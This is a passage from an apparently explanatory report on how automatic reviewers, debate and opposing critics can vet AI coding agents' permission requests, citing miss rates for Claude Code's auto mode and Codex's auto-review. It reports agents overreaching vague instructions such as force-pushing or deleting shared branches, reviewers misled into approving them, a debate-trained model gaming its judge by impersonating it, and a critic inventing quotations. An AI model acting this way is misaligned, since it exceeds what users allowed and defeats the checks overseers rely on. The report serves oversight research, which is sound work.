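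Anthropic handles this uncertainty by treating whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the agent, much as Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical decision-maker does. The parties in their paper could meet that burden by showing evidence, but here the reviewer never sees the agent's evidence. Usually only the user can settle the matter, by giving a more specific instruction.

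### The March 2026 error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published three tests of auto mode. The first used ordinary actions from its employees' real sessions. The second used real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third used model-generated attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
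|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If these rates held for 1,000 requests, 30 of them bad, auto mode would stop about 25 of the bad ones and wrongly refuse about four of the others. It would approve 97% of all requests, the same share as Claude Code's users, who seem to catch far fewer of the bad ones.

The 17% is the least certain of the three figures. It represents about nine actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% is more reliable, but in a session with 100 such actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block would still be about a third (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). The agent usually just has to try again after a wrongful block.

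*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April 2026, found a miss rate well above 17%. It used 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Much of the difference came from edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review and which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. An agent can do harm by editing a configuration file as well as by running a command, and a better reviewer wouldn't catch these edits because auto mode doesn't send them for review.

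### Mistaking a loose instruction for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The branch deletion shows how this can happen. A reviewer can easily recognize that deleting branches from a shared server is hard to undo. But it could still take "clean up old branches" as permission, because the instruction mentions branches and deleting them is one way to clean up, even though the user said nothing about the server or other people's work. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this deletion. However, the reviewer did mistake a similar instruction, "clean up the PR", for permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge changes into shared code. In other cases the reviewer took one earlier approval as permission for a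 similar action.

The first stage had flagged more than half of the missed overreaching actions (10.4 of the 17 percentage points), but the second stage released them. Step-by-step reasoning removed nearly all the wrongful blocks, but it also let the model justify actions it should have blocked. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

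The current rules are stricter about what counts as consent. In auto mode, they never allow the agent to send secrets or private code outside, even if the user asks it to. For other destructive actions, the user has to describe the exact action. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. Even "you can force-push" is too vague, because it names no branch.

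An approval normally covers one action, but a prohibition lasts longer. If the user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks every push until the user lifts the ban. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the message containing the ban. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

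Consent is also easy to lose track of when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so a task the user never requested can look authorised. Claude Code reviews a delegated task before the handover, while it is still clear that the first agent chose it.

OpenAI has also had trouble with the scope of instructions. It revised a review check in October 2026 after two internal tasks disrupted its monitoring of agents. In one, an agent had too broadly interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

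### Facts that don't come from the agent

Several later changes restored some of the reviewer's missing context without giving it the agent's arguments. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and shows the reviewer whether there is any. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository. Organisations can write a small program that attaches facts to an action's result for the reviewer, such as who owns each branch.

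Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions favoured auto mode over manual approval at every level of severity. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison can't show which part of auto mode helped or whether an opponent would have caught more.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files and run commands but can't reach the network or change files elsewhere. It needs approval only to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

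Trębacz and colleagues also explain why a separate model should decide. Training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer's only task is to decide whether the action should run. Separating them also lets developers test and improve the approval policy on its own.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this separation. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. In one arrangement, the agent saw a summary of the changes after each command and could undo them. It undid changes in 66 of the 102 runs, and 35% of the tasks still ended in harm. When a separate model read a report of the changes before they became final, only 8% of the tasks ended in harm. The second arrangement also moved the decision earlier, so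 the separation may not account for the whole difference.

Codex's reviewer reads much more than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the agent's relevant actions and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing, but it rarely does.

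The request can include the agent's own justification. In *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, a change to Codex's code from when the reviewer was called Guardian, OpenAI kept the justification as one field of the request but stopped repeating it elsewhere. In another change, *prompt changes to guardian (#14263)*, OpenAI told the reviewer to treat everything it reads about the action as untrusted evidence, and to be more cautious when something is missing. Anthropic removes the persuasive text instead of warning its reviewer about it.

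| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's explanations | Left out | Included, except hidden reasoning |
| Results of earlier actions | Mostly left out | Included where relevant |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |
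| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

The miss rates don't show which design is better, because one comes from real cases and the other from invented ones. Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code or sending data out. It refused 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included, though the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases were not serious. On MonitoringBench, a set of harder tests, it caught 96.1% of the runs. A run counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it, which is easier than stopping every harmful step.

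OpenAI measured the reviewer's 99% approval rate on requests that its own employees had approved. This agreement is good for usability, but it is weak evidence of safety because users approve bad requests too. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but the reviewer still checks the attempt and can refuse it again.

In adversarial tests for Anthropic, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the reviewer received more context, and no prompt injections succeeded against Claude Code with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. This difference reflects the agents more than the reviewers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without a reviewer. Auto-review reduced the success rate more, from 19% to 5.83%. OpenAI's own testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, and Trębacz and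 colleagues warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Whether an opponent would still help

An opponent adds less when a neutral reviewer already catches most bad requests. In the earlier cost example, an opponent that raised the catch rate from 30% to 80% broke even when a bad request did about $600 of harm. If auto mode already catches 83%, an opponent can add at most 17 points. At the same costs, the break-even harm rises to about $1,760 if the opponent catches everything auto mode misses, and to about $3,500 if it catches only half. An opponent would then cost more than it saved for most of an agent's daily commands, but it could still be worthwhile for a command that could delete a live database.

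The economists' case for two partisans is also weaker when developers can train a neutral reviewer for accuracy. If the main danger of one-sidedness is a persuasive requester, removing the agent's explanations addresses it without requiring extra resources.

Still, an opponent should be good at correcting the reviewer's most common error. When the reviewer accepts "clean up old branches" as permission, it has the relevant facts but gives too little weight to the objection that the user never mentioned the server. An opponent would raise that objection every time, but it might also raise equally plausible objections to actions the user did want. Auto mode's first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. However, that stage gives no reasons, and a written objection might help the second stage distinguish the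 two groups better. Neither company reports having tried this.

An action can be unfair to other people even if the user consents to it. Auto mode protects shared resources by default, but a user can lift many of these protections by naming the resource. If a user tells the agent to delete a particular branch on the server, the reviewer may correctly find that the user authorised it, even though the branch belongs to a colleague who still needs it. An opponent assigned to represent absent colleagues would check whose branch it is. An organisation could get some of the same protection from a fixed rule against deleting other people's branches.

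An opponent is less useful when the text of the request doesn't reveal the danger. The command `make clean` runs whatever instructions a file called the Makefile contains under "clean". In one project this might delete temporary files, and in another the source code. Wu and colleagues gave each of their 102 dangerous tasks a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Without any approver, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and with auto mode 63% did. (They used an OpenAI model as auto mode's reviewer, so Anthropic's own model might have done better.)

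They then varied what their own approver could read:

| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and a report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
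| The command and a report of the actual effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The system produces the report by running the command in an isolated copy of the project and recording what changes. More conversation made the approver more suspicious of dangerous and harmless commands alike, while the report let it tell them apart. An opponent that read only the text would have the same problem, because it could make an identical case against a dangerous command and its harmless twin.

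When the approver had the report, it did slightly better without the conversation than with it, which fits Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's words. But the user's wishes are unusually easy to guess in these tasks, since hardly anyone who runs a build tool wants it to destroy their source code. The advantage of Wu and colleagues' approver over auto mode's reviewer was also smaller on SABER, a set of 682 more varied tasks, where 10.0% ended in harm with the approver and 14.8% with the reviewer.

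A trial run would not settle whether to allow the branch deletion, because the branches are on a server that the isolated copy can't reach. The report would show only that the command had tried to connect. Learning more requires querying the server for who owns each branch and whether its work exists elsewhere. That query changes nothing, so Claude Code could run it automatically before the reviewer decides, as it already does with `git status`.

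## Debate between AI models before a judge

An automatic reviewer has to think of the case against a request by itself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving this job to a second model, so that people could supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for them to check unaided. Their procedure, debate, has five steps:

1. Two models see a question, such as whether to take a certain action.
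2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most useful true information.
5. One model wins and the other loses, and training rewards each of them only for winning.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but now only has to check whether one can arrive in time. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out the beaches, the weather in August and every other destination.

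Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a model's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question.

"AI safety via debate" proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. After training, a model could answer without an opponent. For an agent, the paper suggested one debate per action during training. A counter-party to a permission request would instead argue during deployment, while the action waits for approval. Many of the debate experiments test something closer to this second use.

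### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem about computing. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that has to finish in polynomial time, which means that its running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a program can solve the problems in a class called P. If one adviser can hand it a solution *x* to check, it can solve those in NP, where the answer is yes if some *x* satisfies *H*. An opponent who may give any reply *y* makes the test stricter:

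there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts

Here *q* is the question. The adviser now needs a case that survives every objection. With more turns, the judge can handle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

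Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, and the judge can only add and test whether one number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

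The theorem shows how much a limited judge could learn from perfect debaters, but not that people judge as reliably as a program or that training produces perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. Bob has to know which half contains the error each time to win the prime game. Debate also can't settle a fact that neither side can show to the judge, such as how a coin landed if nobody uncovers it.

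### One adviser or two

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced the usual comparison for debate, which they call consultancy: a single expert argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as that judge. A user facing a permission request is also in this position. The difference in accuracy between consultancy and debate is therefore the closest thing in AI research to a measurement of what an opponent adds.

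Consultancy is an imperfect match for permission requests, because the consultant in most experiments has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. A coding agent's requests are mostly acceptable, and the agent usually isn't trying to deceive anyone. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the model chooses the answer it defends. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) measures how much more a procedure rewards a model for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge.

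### Experiments with a hidden story

Michael and colleagues asked people to judge questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Experts who had the story could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Many of the experts were members of a university debating team, and others were GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI experts and both human and AI judges.

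| Experts and judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 experts, human judges | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the cases the judge got wrong, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the decisive evidence. GPT-4 was much less convincing than the human consultants when it argued for a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer, perhaps because they caught it in clumsy lies. This helps explain why adding an opponent didn't help judges when the consultant was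 GPT-4.

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Julian Michael pointed out that their AI judge had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. The 54% in the table therefore partly reflects how readily this particular judge agreed with the consultant.

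It matters even more that the debaters can read a story the judge can't see. An opponent who can quote from it can correct errors in the judge's file, as a lawyer with access to the FBI's records might have done in the Carter Page case. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton also tested tasks such as maths and logic, in which the judge could see as much as the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that debate did not do significantly better on these tasks than asking the judge directly. An opponent with nothing new to show has to improve the judge's reasoning, which seems to be harder.

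Accuracy on evenly balanced questions can also overstate how much an opponent would help with permission requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, and judges make errors at the same rates as in Michael and colleagues' experiments with human experts. In consultancy, the judge would catch 18 of the bad requests and wrongly refuse about 116 of the others. (This assumes that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right, which is consistent with their overall accuracy of 74%.) With debate, the judge would catch 25 and wrongly refuse about 155, or about five more wrongful refusals for each extra bad request caught. A judge who knew that 97% of requests were fine would demand stronger evidence before refusing, but the experiments don't show how well people make that adjustment.

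### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no prior view. Approvers often do, and newer experiments have tested whether debate can overcome it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with different beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants often strengthened the beliefs of people they agreed with, whether or not those beliefs were right, and often met resistance from people they disagreed with.

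Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people for five experiments and had about half start with a false general belief. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

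The improvement within the debate group is unlikely to be chance. The comparison between the groups is weaker, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had about 92 and 80 members, and with so few people, a nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily arise by chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not very reassuring for someone who has to decide whether to delete a database. Accuracy reached 75% when the researchers kept only judgments made with at least 85% confidence, but these were little more than a quarter of the total.

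Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop might be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is almost certainly a real decline. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate made it hold that belief more firmly. Adding an opponent could therefore make a company's automatic reviewer worse, so the company would have to test the two together.

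### Code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a setting closer to a coding agent's work. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole task, and neither copy had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

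The critic raised scores by 7 to 16 percentage points over open consultancy in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one failed pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions before adding a critic.

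In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. If the opponent in the earlier cost example reduced approvals of bad requests by the same amount, without adding wrongful refusals, it would break even when a bad request does between $1,000 and $1,370 of harm.

On the code tasks, the researchers also replaced the critic with a second consultant, which supplied another solution and more argument but no independent check. This didn't produce the same gain, which fits the economists' prediction that a second sender helps only if it has a reason to reveal something different.

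Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. The judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it read the rebuttals. This is encouraging for anyone who has to approve requests quickly. Carro and colleagues' debates could run to 600 words, which takes an ordinary reader two and a half minutes, while a single 100-word objection takes about 25 seconds.

Weak judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus for the judge to check. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges, perhaps because they could learn from the models' opposing arguments.

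### Training models to debate

Most of these debaters were only instructed to argue, not trained to do it. Training may make them better at finding the truth or at manipulating the judge. An early attempt at such training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used the hidden-story questions and improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%, according to the Google DeepMind report.

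In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. In the one-sided version, the model, called Alice, soon learned to exploit the judge by declaring problems flawed and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such impersonations.

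In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

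If a company trains a coding agent on tasks where an automatic reviewer can block its actions, the agent may learn what gets past the reviewer. An opposing model during training could make that harder, even if the company removes that model before release.

The opponent can learn to cheat as well. In preliminary runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited him to 150 words. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because he was rewarded for it. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal then helped, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which the critic also learned to win with spurious objections, even as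 the solver's accuracy improved. Such objections to permission requests would lead to more wrongful refusals.

It isn't clear that the opponent needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge liked best. On programming problems, this made the chosen answers less accurate when the judge heard only one side. Adding an ordinary critic fixed that, and selecting the most effective critiques didn't measurably improve accuracy further. The main test covered only 28 questions, so a small gain could have gone undetected.

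### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting game, Bob can always point to the half that contains the error, but in a real argument he may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing why. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 plausible claims, one of which is false. Bob can't tell which, and the judge has time to check only one. If Bob picks at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise the judge sees a claim that holds up and may side with Alice. In this kind of argument, called an obfuscated argument, Alice may not know where the flaw is either, so questioning her might not reveal it.

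An agent could produce such an argument without bad intent. It might say that a change to a database is safe because it examined 100 programs that use the database and found that none will break. An opponent with experience of similar changes may doubt this but be unable to say which program will break.

One earlier modification of debate, cross-examination, lets each debater hold the other to its earlier statements. The Google DeepMind report explains that this penalizes a model for changing its story to suit the debate. It works against a debater that would have to contradict itself to keep lying, but not against a debater that gives the same mistaken answer every time.

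*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then pick a claim and argue that the probability Bob gave it is too high or too low.

In a simplified version of the example, Bob gives each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, its probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To win, Alice has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong. She can't do that if she can't tell the false claim from the others, so Bob can cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the flaw.

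But Bob can use the same numbers against a sound argument. If all 100 claims are true, each of his estimates is only one percentage point too low, which is hard to prove, yet the conclusion's probability again drops to 37%. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that survives small errors in the probabilities, a property the paper calls stability. Without it, Alice may fail to establish something true, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument. For a permission request, the procedure would then err by refusing acceptable actions, not by approving bad ones. This guarantee assumes that both models have learned to play well, which training with an unreliable judge may not achieve.

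An approver has the simpler option of refusing any request whose safety depends on more claims than anyone can check. The agent could then make the database change in ten smaller steps, or try it on a copy. A scientist who wants the answer to a hard question can't avoid a long argument so easily.

### A debate over the branches

Suppose the agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" has to defend its command to the user against an opponent that can read the repository. The command would delete 14 branches from the shared server. The agent says that nobody has changed any of them for two months and that the team has already merged their contents into the main version. The opponent objects that one branch, created by a colleague called Priya, contains three saved changes that Git doesn't list as merged. The agent replies that the team combined those changes into one when merging them,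 so Git no longer recognises the originals. The opponent answers that the combined change leaves out one file, and that Priya's branch has the only copy on the server.

So far, the debate has worked as Irving and colleagues intended. The user hasn't had to read the history of 14 branches, and a quick search for one file will show which side is right. The agent's reply was useful too, because without it the user might have believed that all three changes would be lost.

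The agent then says that Priya probably has a copy on her laptop. Neither model can check the laptop, so the opponent can only point out that someone should ask her.

Next, the opponent argues that the user meant the copies of the branches on their own machine. The agent answers that the user complained last week about the long list of branches on the server. Both readings are plausible, and the user already knows which is right. The agent could have settled this before the debate by asking, "Your machine, the server or both?" An automatic reviewer acting as judge wouldn't have that information, so the more persuasive model may win.

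In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the right answer to an ambiguous question was whatever the question's writer had marked as correct. Outside the laboratory, what a question means depends on the judge's own situation and goals, so they suggest that debaters might ask the judge questions before choosing sides. They also warn that a debater could talk the judge into an interpretation that works against the judge's interests.

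Finally, the models disagree about whether anyone will need Priya's branch next month. The experiments could score judges because someone knew the right answer, but nobody yet knows whether the branch will be needed. If the user refuses the deletion, nobody may ever learn whether it would have done harm. Developers could train on old cases with known outcomes, but few of these would be requests that a user had refused.

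| Point in dispute | What would settle it | What an opponent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the file exists elsewhere on the server | A search | Tells the user which file to look for |
| Whether Priya has a copy | Priya's answer | A reason to ask her |
| Whether the user meant the server | The user's answer | A reminder that the instruction is ambiguous |
| Whether anyone will need the branch | Nothing available now | A reason to check whether the deletion can be undone |

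The last disagreement is easier to settle if the opponent asks what the user can recover instead of making predictions. Someone can check now whether the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days. If it doesn't, the agent can save a copy of Priya's branch before deleting it, or delete only the other 13.

The usual debate experiment doesn't allow partial approval, because the judge has to pick one of two answers or accept or reject a solution. None of the experiments described here tested debates over an agent's proposed actions. An obvious next step would be to test such debates, letting the judge approve part of a request and rewarding the opponent for the harm it prevents.

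## Reviewers assigned to argue against a request

A debate needs two advocates. It takes less work to leave the agent's request as it is and add a red-team reviewer, a person or model assigned to make the strongest case against the proposed action. The user or an automatic reviewer then reads both and decides whether to approve the action. The red-team reviewer can't block anything, so a bad objection does harm only if the approver believes it or wastes time on it.

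A red-team reviewer in the strict sense argues against every request, regardless of its merits. Most models researchers have tested are critics, which object only if they find a problem.

### Critics that find bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticised code written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the model learned to write critiques that would rank highly. Because the programmers knew where the bugs were, they could tell a critique that found the problem from one that only sounded good.

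CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also found faults in answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem in such an answer, a second rater who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without critiques. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

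CriticGPT also reported many trivial or non-existent bugs. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. People who started from the model's draft and removed comments they disagreed with wrote fuller critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than the model alone. These results all came from short pieces of code, and the critic had no access to the rest of a project.

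### Code review at scale

OpenAI's later code reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. OpenAI accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. By its reasoning, a comment is worth making if

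P(correct) × harm avoided > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

An opponent could use the same test to decide when to object to a permission request. Suppose that checking an objection takes a minute of the user's time, worth $1, and that a false alarm costs another $2 in lost trust. An objection that could save $2,000 of work is then worth raising even if it has only a 0.2% chance of being right. One that could save $5 needs about a 43% chance. But the formula assumes that the cost of a false alarm is fixed, and users will soon stop reading objections from an opponent that is wrong 499 times out of 500.

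OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely on its own, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. Two broader studies looked at open-source projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared suggestions from AI agents with those from people.

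| Study | What counted as success | Success rate for AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code after the comment | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% (people's suggestions: 56.5%) |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Marking a discussion as resolved takes one click and doesn't require changing the code, so the figures of 55–73% probably overstate how often the comments were useful. The 16.6% figure understates it, because it excludes cases where the developer fixed the problem in another way. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply, developers had done this in 24% of cases. Another 29% of the suggestions were wrong.

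### AI devil's advocates in human decisions

Someone reading comments on a pull request is already looking for faults, whereas a user answering a permission prompt can just accept the request. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the user's situation. In it, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw an AI model's prediction, which it could accept, and discussed it before deciding.

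In most groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. It argued against either the AI model's prediction or the group's majority opinion, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part in the whole discussion. Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the AI's prediction throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly seven percentage points at most. It only just reached statistical significance, which is weak evidence with four versions tested. A red-team reviewer should mainly reduce how often groups follow the AI when it is wrong, but no version did so significantly.

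The advocates hardly changed how demanding or frustrating people found the work. But members of the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also rated their teammates' contributions less useful, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument was uncomfortable. Users of a coding agent might switch off a reviewer that argues against requests for the same reason, even if it was helping them.

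Some people also stopped listening when the advocate repeated itself. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a current one would probably repeat itself less.

The effort seems worthwhile only if people can see a benefit. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate joined groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing. Another would have preferred to decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same, because that took less energy.

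An opposing reviewer can also speak for people who are absent. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students redesigned a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. For one group, an AI agent wrote short objections on behalf of city staff, residents and others with a stake in the site. These students reported reconsidering more, and made more improvements to their proposals, than students who only reviewed their own work.

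A third group did the same after receiving only written instructions for thinking through the same conflicts. Much of the benefit therefore came from the questions rather than from having an opponent, although students who worked with the agent produced and discarded more ideas. The study measured changes to the proposals, but not whether the finished websites would have served anyone better.

An opponent could also argue only when the user is likely to approve without thinking. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI advice after reading reasons why it might be wrong. It proposes giving such reasons only when the user's trust is high. A coding tool could treat a long run of very quick approvals as a sign of high trust.

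### Objections that people learn to ignore

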